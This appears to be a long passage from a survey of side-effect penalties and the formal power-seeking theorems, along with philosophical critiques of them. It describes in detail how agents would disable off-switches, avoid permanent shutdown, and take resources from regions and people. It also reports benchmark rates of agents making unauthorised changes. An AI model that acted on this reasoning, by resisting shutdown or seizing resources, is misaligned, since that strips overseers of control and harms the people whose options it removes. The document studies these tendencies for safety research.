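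In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in the same game with a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network trained to compress images of the game. On four tasks, AUP disturbed the green patterns about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as much as the same learning algorithm did without a penalty. It earned less reward than that algorithm on the third task and 11% more on the fourth.

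A plain penalty for any difference from the starting state protected the green patterns better than AUP did on two of the three tasks where nothing appeared at random. On the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the plain penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP's auxiliary goal also needed some structure. Using a random projection of the image as the goal, which is closer to the random goals of the small boards, helped a lot on the fourth task but only slightly on the others. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

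*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents rather than penalising agents for them. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to AUP. It replaces attainable values with scores from weaker models, and in one text game it reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. However, the scores reflect what the weaker models object to, not how many options an action leaves open. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guard that grades the reversibility of an agent's calls to other software before they run.

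*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents make changes the user hasn't authorised. It tested 11 language models, most of which now have successors, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because on those tasks any change made before asking a question counted as a violation. On the other tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

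The benchmark counts unauthorised actions as violations whether or not they can be undone. Forwarding the wrong email and adding an unwanted comment to a ticket both count, although the agent may be able to delete the comment but can't unsend the email. Permanently deleting a folder at the user's request wouldn't count, even though it closes off many options. The results therefore show that successful agents cause side effects, but not whether an option-based penalty would prevent the ones that matter most.

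### A bucket of water

All these measures depend on how the designer describes the world. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the difficulty with a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody will ever gather the same molecules again, but if the bucket held ordinary tap water, somebody can refill it and nothing of value is lost. If it held a solution carefully prepared for a factory, the loss may be serious. The measures penalise both spills heavily if the designer's model records every molecule, and penalise neither if it records only how full the bucket is.

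Exact states rarely recur. In the sushi restaurant, the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the unreachability penalty is always at its maximum and has no effect on the agent's choices. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* offers a version of reachability based on similarity. If δ is the distance between a target and the state the agent ends up in, the agent gets credit of e^−δ instead of all or nothing. A refilled bucket at a distance of 0.01 from the original counts as 99% reached, and one at a distance of 3 counts as 5%. This solves the problem if the distance is small for tap water and large for the factory's solution, but that requires the designer, or the people who supply the data, to have already specified which differences matter.

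Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but these weights can be awkward to choose. Suppose the left vase is precious and the right one is cheap. Breaking the cheap vase makes the state with both vases whole unreachable, so that state must have little weight if the penalty is to be small. The designer must instead put most of the weight on the state in which the precious vase is whole and the cheap one is broken, even if nobody wants that state in particular. An auxiliary goal can express the same preference directly, by giving a reward of 1 for every step in which the precious vase is whole, whatever has happened to the other. The agent then loses all future reward from this goal if it breaks the precious vase, but none if it breaks only the cheap one.

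These replies require the designer to do some of the work the penalty was meant to save. The penalty may still be worth using, because one goal that involves a clean floor covers spilled paint, mud and broken glass without listing any of them. But the designer has to choose goals that relate to what people care about, and cannot rely on counting states.

Counting reachable states works even less well when resources are finite. In the workshop with a battery and no charger, an agent in the hall with three units of charge can reach six combinations of place and charge, counting its present one but not "off". After walking to room A, it can reach four. It therefore incurs a penalty for losing two states, though it has only walked, and it incurs another for every later walk. With γ = 1, a charger in the hall removes the penalty. When a supply cannot be replenished, the penalty applies to all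 work that uses it, and only suitable weights or goals can separate waste from ordinary use.

### Whose options?

An agent that wants to preserve its own options has a reason to stay switched on. If it expects to be shut down, it will lose every option unless it disables the off-switch. A penalty that counts only lost options does not discourage this, because disabling the switch leaves the agent able to do more than if it had done nothing. This is why a version of AUP that penalises only losses fails the off-switch test. It is also why the ability to achieve many goals is treated as a kind of power in the theorems on power-seeking.

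AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, and staying on when inaction would have led to shutdown is a very large gain. The comparison with inaction must extend far enough ahead to include the shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, when the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling it at once has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with doing nothing until the shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

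This protection depends on shutdown being permanent. Suppose an operator restarts the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. Being off is then worth about 240 under the same goal, so disabling the switch changes that value by only about 10. The agent usually also has less to gain by resisting, unless its task has a deadline that will pass before the restart. Experiments also suggest that the details of shutdown matter. In the 2018 tests, relative reachability penalties that counted gains stopped the agent from disabling a switch that would end the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that this did not hold in another environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also found that every penalty based on the starting state passed their off-switch test, whereas the starting-state version of AUP failed the test by Turner and colleagues.

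A penalty that counts gains in options as well as losses would penalise an agent as much for mending a broken vase as for breaking it, since both change what the agent can achieve by the same amount. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty hinders useful changes more than one that counts only losses.

Both kinds of penalty measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. Suppose somebody is working in room B when the agent locks the door from the hall and keeps the key. The agent can still go everywhere, so its reachability penalty is zero, even with γ = 1 and a full set of states for its position. The person, who could reach three rooms before, can now reach only one. Stepwise inaction keeps the agent from taking the customer's sushi, but it doesn't help here. The baseline only determines which two situations are compared, and the agent's abilities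 are the same in both.

The natural fix is to calculate reachability or attainable value for the other person as well. By that measure, locking the door puts two-thirds of the rooms out of that person's reach. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier method, empathic deep Q-learning, that preserves the value another agent can attain. Such a method requires a model of who is affected and what they can do, which is harder to build than a model of the agent's own moves. It also needs a rule for conflicts. When two people want the last dish on the belt, the agent takes an option away from one by serving the other.

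## The view that permanent shutdown and finite resources make power worth seeking

AUP penalises an agent for keeping itself switched on. This penalty is useful only if agents would otherwise tend to resist shutdown, as many AI researchers expect. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves and gather resources, because an agent that is switched off or has no resources can achieve very little. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence".

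Two papers try to formalize this argument mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) focuses on shutdown, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) focuses on resources. Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this work. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power serves a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the theorems show AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

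### Counting visits

Turner and colleagues need a way to describe an agent's options without knowing its goal. They take an MDP with no rewards and record how often each policy visits each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. The visit distribution of policy π from state s is

f(π, s) = Σ γᵗ × E[e(sₜ)],

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and e(x) is a list with a 1 for state x and a 0 for every other state. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s, using policies that always take the same action in the same state.

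In the workshop with permanent shutdown and γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from the hall to room A and stays there makes one visit to the hall and the equivalent of nine to room A, so its value under any reward function R is R(hall) + 9R(A). From the hall, the agent has six visit distributions. It can stay, move to either room and stay there, enter "off", or walk back and forth between the hall and either room. From "off" it has only one, the equivalent of ten visits to "off".

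Walking back and forth between two places is never the only best plan, because the agent does at least as well by settling in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated and ignore them, which leaves four.

### POWER

A state gives an agent power, on this account, if the agent can do well from there under many different reward functions. The formal measure is

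POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, since V\* would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

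Suppose each of the workshop's four states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in "off" receives that state's reward forever, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. An agent in the hall can go to whichever state has the highest reward and stay there. The highest of the four rewards averages 4/5, which is the hall's POWER. Both values hold for every γ. Room A's POWER is about 0.78 when γ = 0.9, because the agent has to cross the hall to reach room B or "off". It rises to 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

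An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, an agent that walks into room A seeks power compared with one that enters "off", even though it takes nothing from anyone.

The result depends on the distribution of rewards. If only "off" ever carried a reward, no state would have more POWER than "off". Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold for most reward functions, whatever the starting distribution.

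### What "most" means

Permuting a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states, and the set of all the function's permuted versions is called its orbit. If the workshop's rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. A patient agent should end up in "off" in the six versions where "off" has the reward of 10, and in another state in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥most f₂ if every orbit contains at least as many versions with f₁ > f₂ as with f₁ < f₂. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions by permuting which states get which rewards throughout the distribution. They don't need to assume that rewards are uniform or independent, because the inequality must hold in each orbit separately.

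This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because an even split satisfies it and it excludes ties, which can make up more than half of an orbit. Suppose three of the workshop's states carry a reward of 1 and the fourth carries 0. The orbit has four versions, and only the one that puts the 0 in "off" gives a patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In the other three, "off" is as good as any other state. Because those ties are excluded, the count is one version against "off" and none in favor of it. The definition also gives every version equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

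### Doors that close behind the agent

The first main result compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions of policies that take a in s, and let REACH(s, a) be the states the agent can reach after taking a. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of a second set if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first.

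Proposition 6.9 assumes that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). It has two conclusions, each with its own condition, and both hold for every γ from 0 to 1:

- If s ∉ REACH(s, a′), then E[POWER(sₐ)] ≥most E[POWER(sₐ′)], where sₐ and sₐ′ are the states that follow a and a′.
- If the agent in s can reach the states in REACH(s, a) ∪ REACH(s, a′) only by taking a, a′ or an equivalent action, then P(a is optimal in s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal in s).

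The action that keeps more options open tends to give more POWER, provided the agent cannot return to s after taking the other action. It also tends to be optimal, provided no third action leads to any state reachable after either of the two. If a third action exists, this second condition also rules out returning to s. An agent that could return to s after taking a could then take the third action, so every state reachable through that action would also be in REACH(s, a), which the condition forbids.

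Turner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with an agent that must choose one of three exits and cannot return. The right exit leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left exit also leads to two rooms, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other at once. The third exit is shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the figures are as follows.

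| Exit | POWER after taking it | Chance that it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2/3 | 47% |
| Left | 7/12 | 29% |
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 24% |

The proof works by swapping rewards between rooms. If a reward function makes the left exit strictly better than the right, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand rooms with those of their counterparts on the right makes the right exit strictly better. Every version that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

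The workshop meets the condition for POWER but not the one for optimality. An agent can't return from "off", so entering room A tends to give at least as much POWER as shutting down. But room A leads back to the hall and from there to room B, which the agent could also have entered directly. The proposition therefore does not show that entering room A tends to be optimal. With uniformly distributed rewards, staying in the hall, going to A, going to B and entering "off" each have a one-in-four chance of being the best first move.

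More POWER also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Suppose an agent can enter the first or second of three rooms in a row from the street, can move only forward from room to room, and can stay in any room. As γ approaches 1, the first room has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet for a patient agent, going straight to the second room is optimal two times out of three, because the first room is a detour unless it is the best place to stay. Turner and colleagues report the same figures for their own counterexample.

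The proposition is also relevant to the vase in the robot's path. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's options, so Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to tend not to break it immediately. The box-carrying robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, but most permutations of that reward would.

### Staying in a place and entering it

Proposition 6.9 requires the two sides of a fork to match closely, step by step. The other main results are easier to apply because they use the average criterion, under which only the long run counts. They replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions (RSDs), which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. An agent that settles in room A has an RSD of e(A), and one that keeps walking back and forth between the hall and room A has ½e(hall) + ½e(A). RSD(s) is the set of RSDs available from state s.

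Theorem 6.13 takes two subsets of RSD(s), called D and D′. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and suppose no undominated RSD outside D and D′ uses any state that appears in them. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average),

where P(D, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy leads to an RSD in D. So patient agents tend to end up in the larger collection of long-run possibilities.

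The condition about shared states is needed because exchanging the rewards of D and D′ makes D optimal in place of D′ only if every other possibility keeps its value. If a third RSD also used one of the exchanged states, the exchange could raise its value and make it optimal instead.

This theorem is about where an agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it does not predict the actions the agent takes to get there. With "off" blocked, every first move in the workshop leaves every RSD available, so the theorem does not predict the agent's first move. It implies a preference for one action over another only when the two lead to separate sets of RSDs. This cannot happen in a communicating MDP, because the agent could always go back and take the other action. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

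Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent in s can also reach another such state, then

P(RSD(s) without e(x), average) ≥most P({e(x)}, average).

An average-optimal agent therefore tends not to end up in x. If a third such state exists, the opposite inequality fails. In the workshop, with uniform rewards, the agent's best long-run state is "off" with probability 1/4, so it ends up elsewhere with probability 3/4.

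But the same is true of the hall and of both rooms. The corollary isn't specific to shutdown, so the conclusion that agents avoid it needs one more step. An agent that starts in room A enters the hall with probability 3/4, because it has to go there unless A is the best place, but it settles in the hall with probability only 1/4. For "off", the probabilities of entering and staying are both 1/4, because an agent that enters can't leave.

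Turner and colleagues make this step explicitly. Their corollary implies that a robot tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room, though it may idle there for a while. Because the robot can't leave the shutdown state, the corollary also implies that it tends to avoid entering that state at all. If the robot could leave, the corollary would still be true, but a temporary shutdown would be consistent with it. Showing that the robot tends to resist temporary shutdown would therefore need a separate argument.

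When shutdown is permanent, the tendency to avoid it grows with the number of alternatives. If rewards are uniform and the hall has 99 rooms around it instead of two, a patient agent enters "off" about 1% of the time. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Avoiding immediate death is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's score.

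### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Trained agents rarely behave optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces the optimal policy with any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses outcomes probabilistically. Let X and Y be sets of outcomes, and say that a setting favours X if it makes X more likely than Y, and favours Y if the reverse holds. The procedure is retargetable from X to Y if some permutation turns every setting that favours X into one that favours Y. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit (the set of all permutations of a given setting), at least n times as many settings favour Y as favour X.

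In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die at once, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, twice as many, so n is 2. In the workshop, a patient optimiser is retargetable from "off" to the other three states with n = 3, which matches the count of 18 assignments that favour those states to six that favour "off".

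An agent that maximises utility meets the condition, and so does one that picks an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the condition holds for a simple learner that tries several actions and then repeats the one with the highest estimated reward. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its setting, does not meet it.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the procedure chooses between individual moves or destinations. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. An agent that picks one of the workshop's four states at random and goes there ends up in "off" a quarter of the time. An agent that makes a random move at every step is certain to end up in "off", because sooner or later it takes the exit from the hall that leads there. It then stays there because shutdown is permanent, which is also why the corollary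 can imply avoidance.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a treasure-hunting game, the player's first move is one of five actions. Suppose that only descending a ladder avoids death. If a procedure's setting attaches rewards to first moves, the procedure will choose one of the other four actions under most settings, and the player will die. If the setting attaches rewards to later outcomes, the procedure will usually choose to descend, because most of those outcomes require the player to be alive. The theorem therefore supports a tendency to survive only when agents choose among distant outcomes and death permanently removes most of them.

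Skill also affects retargetability. An early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no change of reward could have sent it elsewhere. A different algorithm might be able to explore three further rooms. If a key in the first room carries more reward than a sword outside it, this algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect in this way and will therefore produce agents with stronger power-seeking tendencies.

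### Goals that fit the training

Training makes some goals more likely than others, so a count over all reward functions could be misleading. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which it calls the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, a coin lay at the end of every training level, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

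Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one goal drawn at random from this set. The agent then enters a new situation where one action leads to a terminal shutdown state and it cannot return to any state it visited in training. Swapping the rewards of two new states does not change any reward the agent received in training, so they conclude that the altered goal is still in the set. This conclusion seems to need the further assumption that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, since a large reward there could otherwise have made its training behaviour suboptimal.

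The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which are states that some policy is certain to revisit again and again. If the agent first arrives in one after k steps and returns every m steps, its discounted number of visits is

γ^(k−1)/(1 − γᵐ),

and this grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The shutdown state counts as a single visit. Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal, and the agent could visit some recurrent state more than once in this discounted sense. Exchanging the two states' rewards then makes shutdown suboptimal, because the larger reward now lies where the agent can collect it repeatedly. If n recurrent states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

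The discount factor γ determines which states qualify. A state that is ten steps away and can be revisited only every ten steps scores about 0.6 when γ = 0.9, which is too low to qualify, but about 1.6 when γ = 0.95, which is high enough.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent collects the reward of "off" only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent goes on collecting it forever. Suppose the workshop is the new situation, the agent is in the hall, γ is 0.9 and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem guarantees that at least three-quarters of goals avoid shutdown. But a single reward in "off" beats collecting another reward forever only if it is more than ten times the best of the other three rewards, which happens once in 4,000 draws. If the agent collected the reward of "off" forever, shutdown would be best in one draw in four.

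The smaller figure depends on the assumption that no reward is negative. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, the agent receives a negative reward at every step, and shutting down, which gives it only one such reward, is optimal about 86% of the time. In the version where the agent keeps receiving the "off" reward forever, lowering every reward by 1 makes no difference, because all plans last equally long and lose the same amount. Anyone who argues from a model that counts shutdown as a single reward therefore needs to show that staying on is worthwhile for the agent.

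### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

Their measure does assign a value to resources if the state records them. In the workshop with a battery and no charger, suppose the agent can enter "off" without using any charge. From the hall with three units, it can settle in seven states, counting each combination of place and charge separately. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, its POWER is 7/8. With one unit, it can settle in four states and its POWER is 4/5. With an empty battery, it can settle in two states and its POWER is 2/3.

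Some of this advantage comes from how the modeller describes the world. If rewards depend only on the agent's location, one unit is enough to let it settle in any of the four places, and two more add nothing. The extra POWER comes from allowing the reward for being in room A to differ depending on whether the battery is half full or empty.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources in their model, which divides the world into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent assigns there. Resources can be energy, matter, tools or technology, and actions can consume or produce them. The agent tries to maximize total utility, the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state.

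An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's total utility. Suppose an agent cares only about how many machines stand in a factory, so it is indifferent to the forest next door, which contains fuel. The agent can build 100 machines with its own supplies and 130 with the fuel. It needs a saw to get the fuel, and it still has the saw afterwards.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". Every step gives back at least the resources it used, and some step yields new ones. Their Theorem 2 states when an agent that is indifferent to region i cannot do best by leaving it alone. Let u be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from i. Suppose a cheap lunch in i supplies the resources for some plan elsewhere and needs nothing that this plan is using at the time. If

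U(plan) > u,

then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i. In the example 130 is more than 100, so the agent fells trees.

An agent that cares a little about the wood may still fell it. Let Δ be the largest difference that the wood's condition can make to the agent's utility. Theorem 3 replaces the inequality with U(plan) > u + Δ, so the agent takes the fuel whenever Δ is below 30 machines. If Δ is higher, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes the fuel, which depends on how much utility the agent loses from the damage to the wood.

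### Burning bits

Theorem 2 does not assume that any action is irreversible. An agent can take resources from a region without harming it permanently, for example by setting up solar panels in a clearing and later removing them. The theorem counts this as taking new resources, just as it counts felling every tree.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model lasting damage with an example they call the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

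Suppose the regions the agent cares about contain three 0s, and a region it is indifferent to contains three bits of any kind. If the agent leaves that region alone, it can burn one 0 to flip another and finishes with a single 1. If it burns the three bits there, it can flip all three 0s. In general, if the region it is indifferent to has m bits and the regions it cares about contain at least m 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the former, or all but one. In a region the agent values a little, it also sets nearly every bit to 1 or burns it.

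### Finite, useful and transferable

The reason for taking the fuel disappears if any of several assumptions about it changes.

| Change to the example | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent already has enough fuel to fill the factory with machines | More fuel cannot raise its utility |
| The fuel works in none of its machines | The same |
| The fuel burns only inside the wood | Nothing it gains there helps the factory |

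In each case U(plan) is no higher than u, so Theorem 2 no longer implies that the agent must enter the wood. But by the weaker Theorem 1, if an indifferent agent can take a cheap lunch without disturbing an optimal plan, at least one of its optimal strategies takes it. The agent loses nothing whether it fells the wood or leaves it alone.

The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity in peace. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, however much energy space contains, an agent would leave Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained, and that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The reply is sound within their model, where the agent acts in every region at once and only the final state matters, so working in one more region never delays work in another. An agent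 with limited time might skip a region that is slow to return more than the agent puts in.

They also reply to writers who expect intelligent agents to trade with people rather than rob them. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than force. But the model may understate how much the agent would lose by using force, because what happens in one region can affect another only through the agent's resources. The people in the wood can defend their trees, and perhaps keep the saw, but they can't attack the factory.

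## The view that the power-seeking theorems prove less than is claimed

Turner and colleagues showed that patient agents tend to avoid shutdown, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that agents tend to take resources from places they are indifferent to. People often cite these results to support the much larger claim that capable AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. Several philosophers have asked what else has to be true for that claim to follow.

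### The agent's options and other people's

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the third supports the conclusion that such agents threaten humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

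In the theorems, POWER is an agent's ability to get whatever it values. An agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales, so seeking it doesn't imply trying to disempower people. In Thorstad's view, the result about shutdown is a reply to the proposal to switch off an agent that is already trying to disempower people, and doesn't show that any agent would try.

The theorems cover a change that is irreversible for the agent, which cannot return from "off". Permanent disempowerment would be an irreversible change for people, whose options the theorems do not count.

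A defender can connect the two through conflict. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any suggestion, each of them can decide what is on it. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one gets its way only if the others can't stop it. Suppose an agent's operators have a 1% chance each day of shutting it down permanently. The agent then has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, so if it needs years to reach its goal, it has a reason to make sure nobody can shut it down. This explains why permanent shutdown might motivate an agent to disempower some people, but it doesn't answer the point of the bank example, that the motive need not outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

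Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to the larger claim, since their theorems are about taking resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, suggests that a simple change might remove this threat. The agent could multiply the utility of each act by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic. Felling the wood gave the agent 130 machines instead of 100. If the agent puts that probability at 50%, felling the wood counts as only 65, and it leaves the trees alone. This remedy is weak because it depends entirely on the estimate, and the agent would still fell the wood at anything above 77%.

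### Dreamland

Thorstad's best-known example changes one detail of a problem from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent must make an irreversible choice between two sets of rooms and shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. What it does there can be harmless, such as counting sheep.

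Suppose the agent can also stay in any of these states. Once Dreamland has three states, it contains a copy of the right-hand rooms, which were previously the most attractive exit. Dreamland now ranks above those rooms by the same proposition that ranked them above shutdown. The figures below assume independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1.

| States behind the third exit | POWER after taking it | Chance that it is optimal |
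|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 1/2 | 24% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 49% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 76% |
| 100 | 100/101 | 97% |

The third exit is equally irreversible in every row. Agents that tended to avoid one state they couldn't leave now tend to enter a whole region they can't leave. The theorem therefore compares how many possibilities follow each step, and doesn't show that agents avoid irreversible steps. The modeller decides what counts as a separate possibility. If an agent cares which of 100 sheep it is counting, it has 100 different futures in Dreamland. If it doesn't care, all 100 states have the same reward and the chance of entering falls back to 24%.

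Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but it means that counting states doesn't predict behaviour unless we know what the agent values. The argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on such a count.

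A more detailed description of the state can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose the state records every command the agent has issued, and the agent can go on issuing commands when it is off, although they have no effect. Over a fixed number of steps, every first move leads to the same number of possible records. If each complete record has its own random reward, shutting down is as likely to be the best first move as any other action. Shutdown no longer stands out because every action lengthens the record and is therefore irreversible. Nobody expects agents to care about commands that do nothing, but that expectation is a belief about their goals.

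Defenders have a reasonable reply to each side of the dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, somebody still has to build it, and it would presumably run on a computer that people could unplug. An agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have the same reason to protect that computer as other agents have to avoid shutdown. If agents would see Dreamland as a single outcome, defenders can say that being off is one too, whereas an agent that stays on can affect the world, and goals may differ about almost anything in it. This second reply is plausible, but it defends the conclusion about shutdown with an assumption about what agents care about, which the theorem was not supposed to require.

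### Counting goals nobody has

Suppose an agent faces the original three exits and gets a reward of 3 in shutdown, 2 in each of the two inner rooms on the left, 1 in each of those on the right and 0 elsewhere. It will shut down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one of the inner rooms on the right, it will go right instead. Thorstad calls such swaps "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them.

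We might still infer from the exchanges that the agent's designers could easily have produced an agent with the exchanged rewards, so we are lucky if they didn't. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging the values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, some crime is the best option under 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values. The share that favours crime has risen from half to three-quarters, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

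Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial answer that builds on their result about retargetable agents. They speculate that training a capable agent with different reward settings would give it different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem addresses the objection more directly, because it counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training and exchanges rewards only between new states. But it gives each exchanged goal the same weight as the original, so it leaves out generalisation from training. A person's upbringing, for example, has presumably ruled out the goals of a robber. Exchanging the values of helping and robbing one old lady he hasn't yet met would still fit everything he has done so far, but his upbringing is unlikely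 to have given him that goal, because he generalises from other cases.

How well AI systems generalise is an empirical question, and Thorstad offers little evidence on it. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it said no on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do if it had the chance. Tarsney adds that a defender doesn't need to show that most agents would seek power, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is "more than enough to worry about". However, counting permutations doesn't establish that probability, or any other, unless someone shows that the permuted goals are about equally likely.

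### What random desires favour

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI's goals might be random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Each way the world could turn out (a "world") has a number measuring how well it satisfies her desires. We expect the same number for every world, think it equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and get no information about the other worlds from learning the number for one. Each world includes which choice Sia makes, so she may care about the choice itself.

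Gallow proves that, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she can be more likely to choose some than others. If her utilities for worlds follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a certain world, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average of four random numbers, so it varies half as much and is less often extreme. The certain option is best about 40% of the time and each uncertain one about 30%.

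Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day she must either take that day's prize or wait for the next, and if she waits until the last day, she must take the last prize. If every prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a four in five chance of waiting on the first day. This holds whether she makes a complete plan and sticks to it or predicts what she will want to do at each later stage.

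A third bias is towards keeping her present desires. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever of two prizes she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will make her take the first. When the numbers for all the worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three, because it gives her the better of two random numbers instead of just one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general principle behind this and argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

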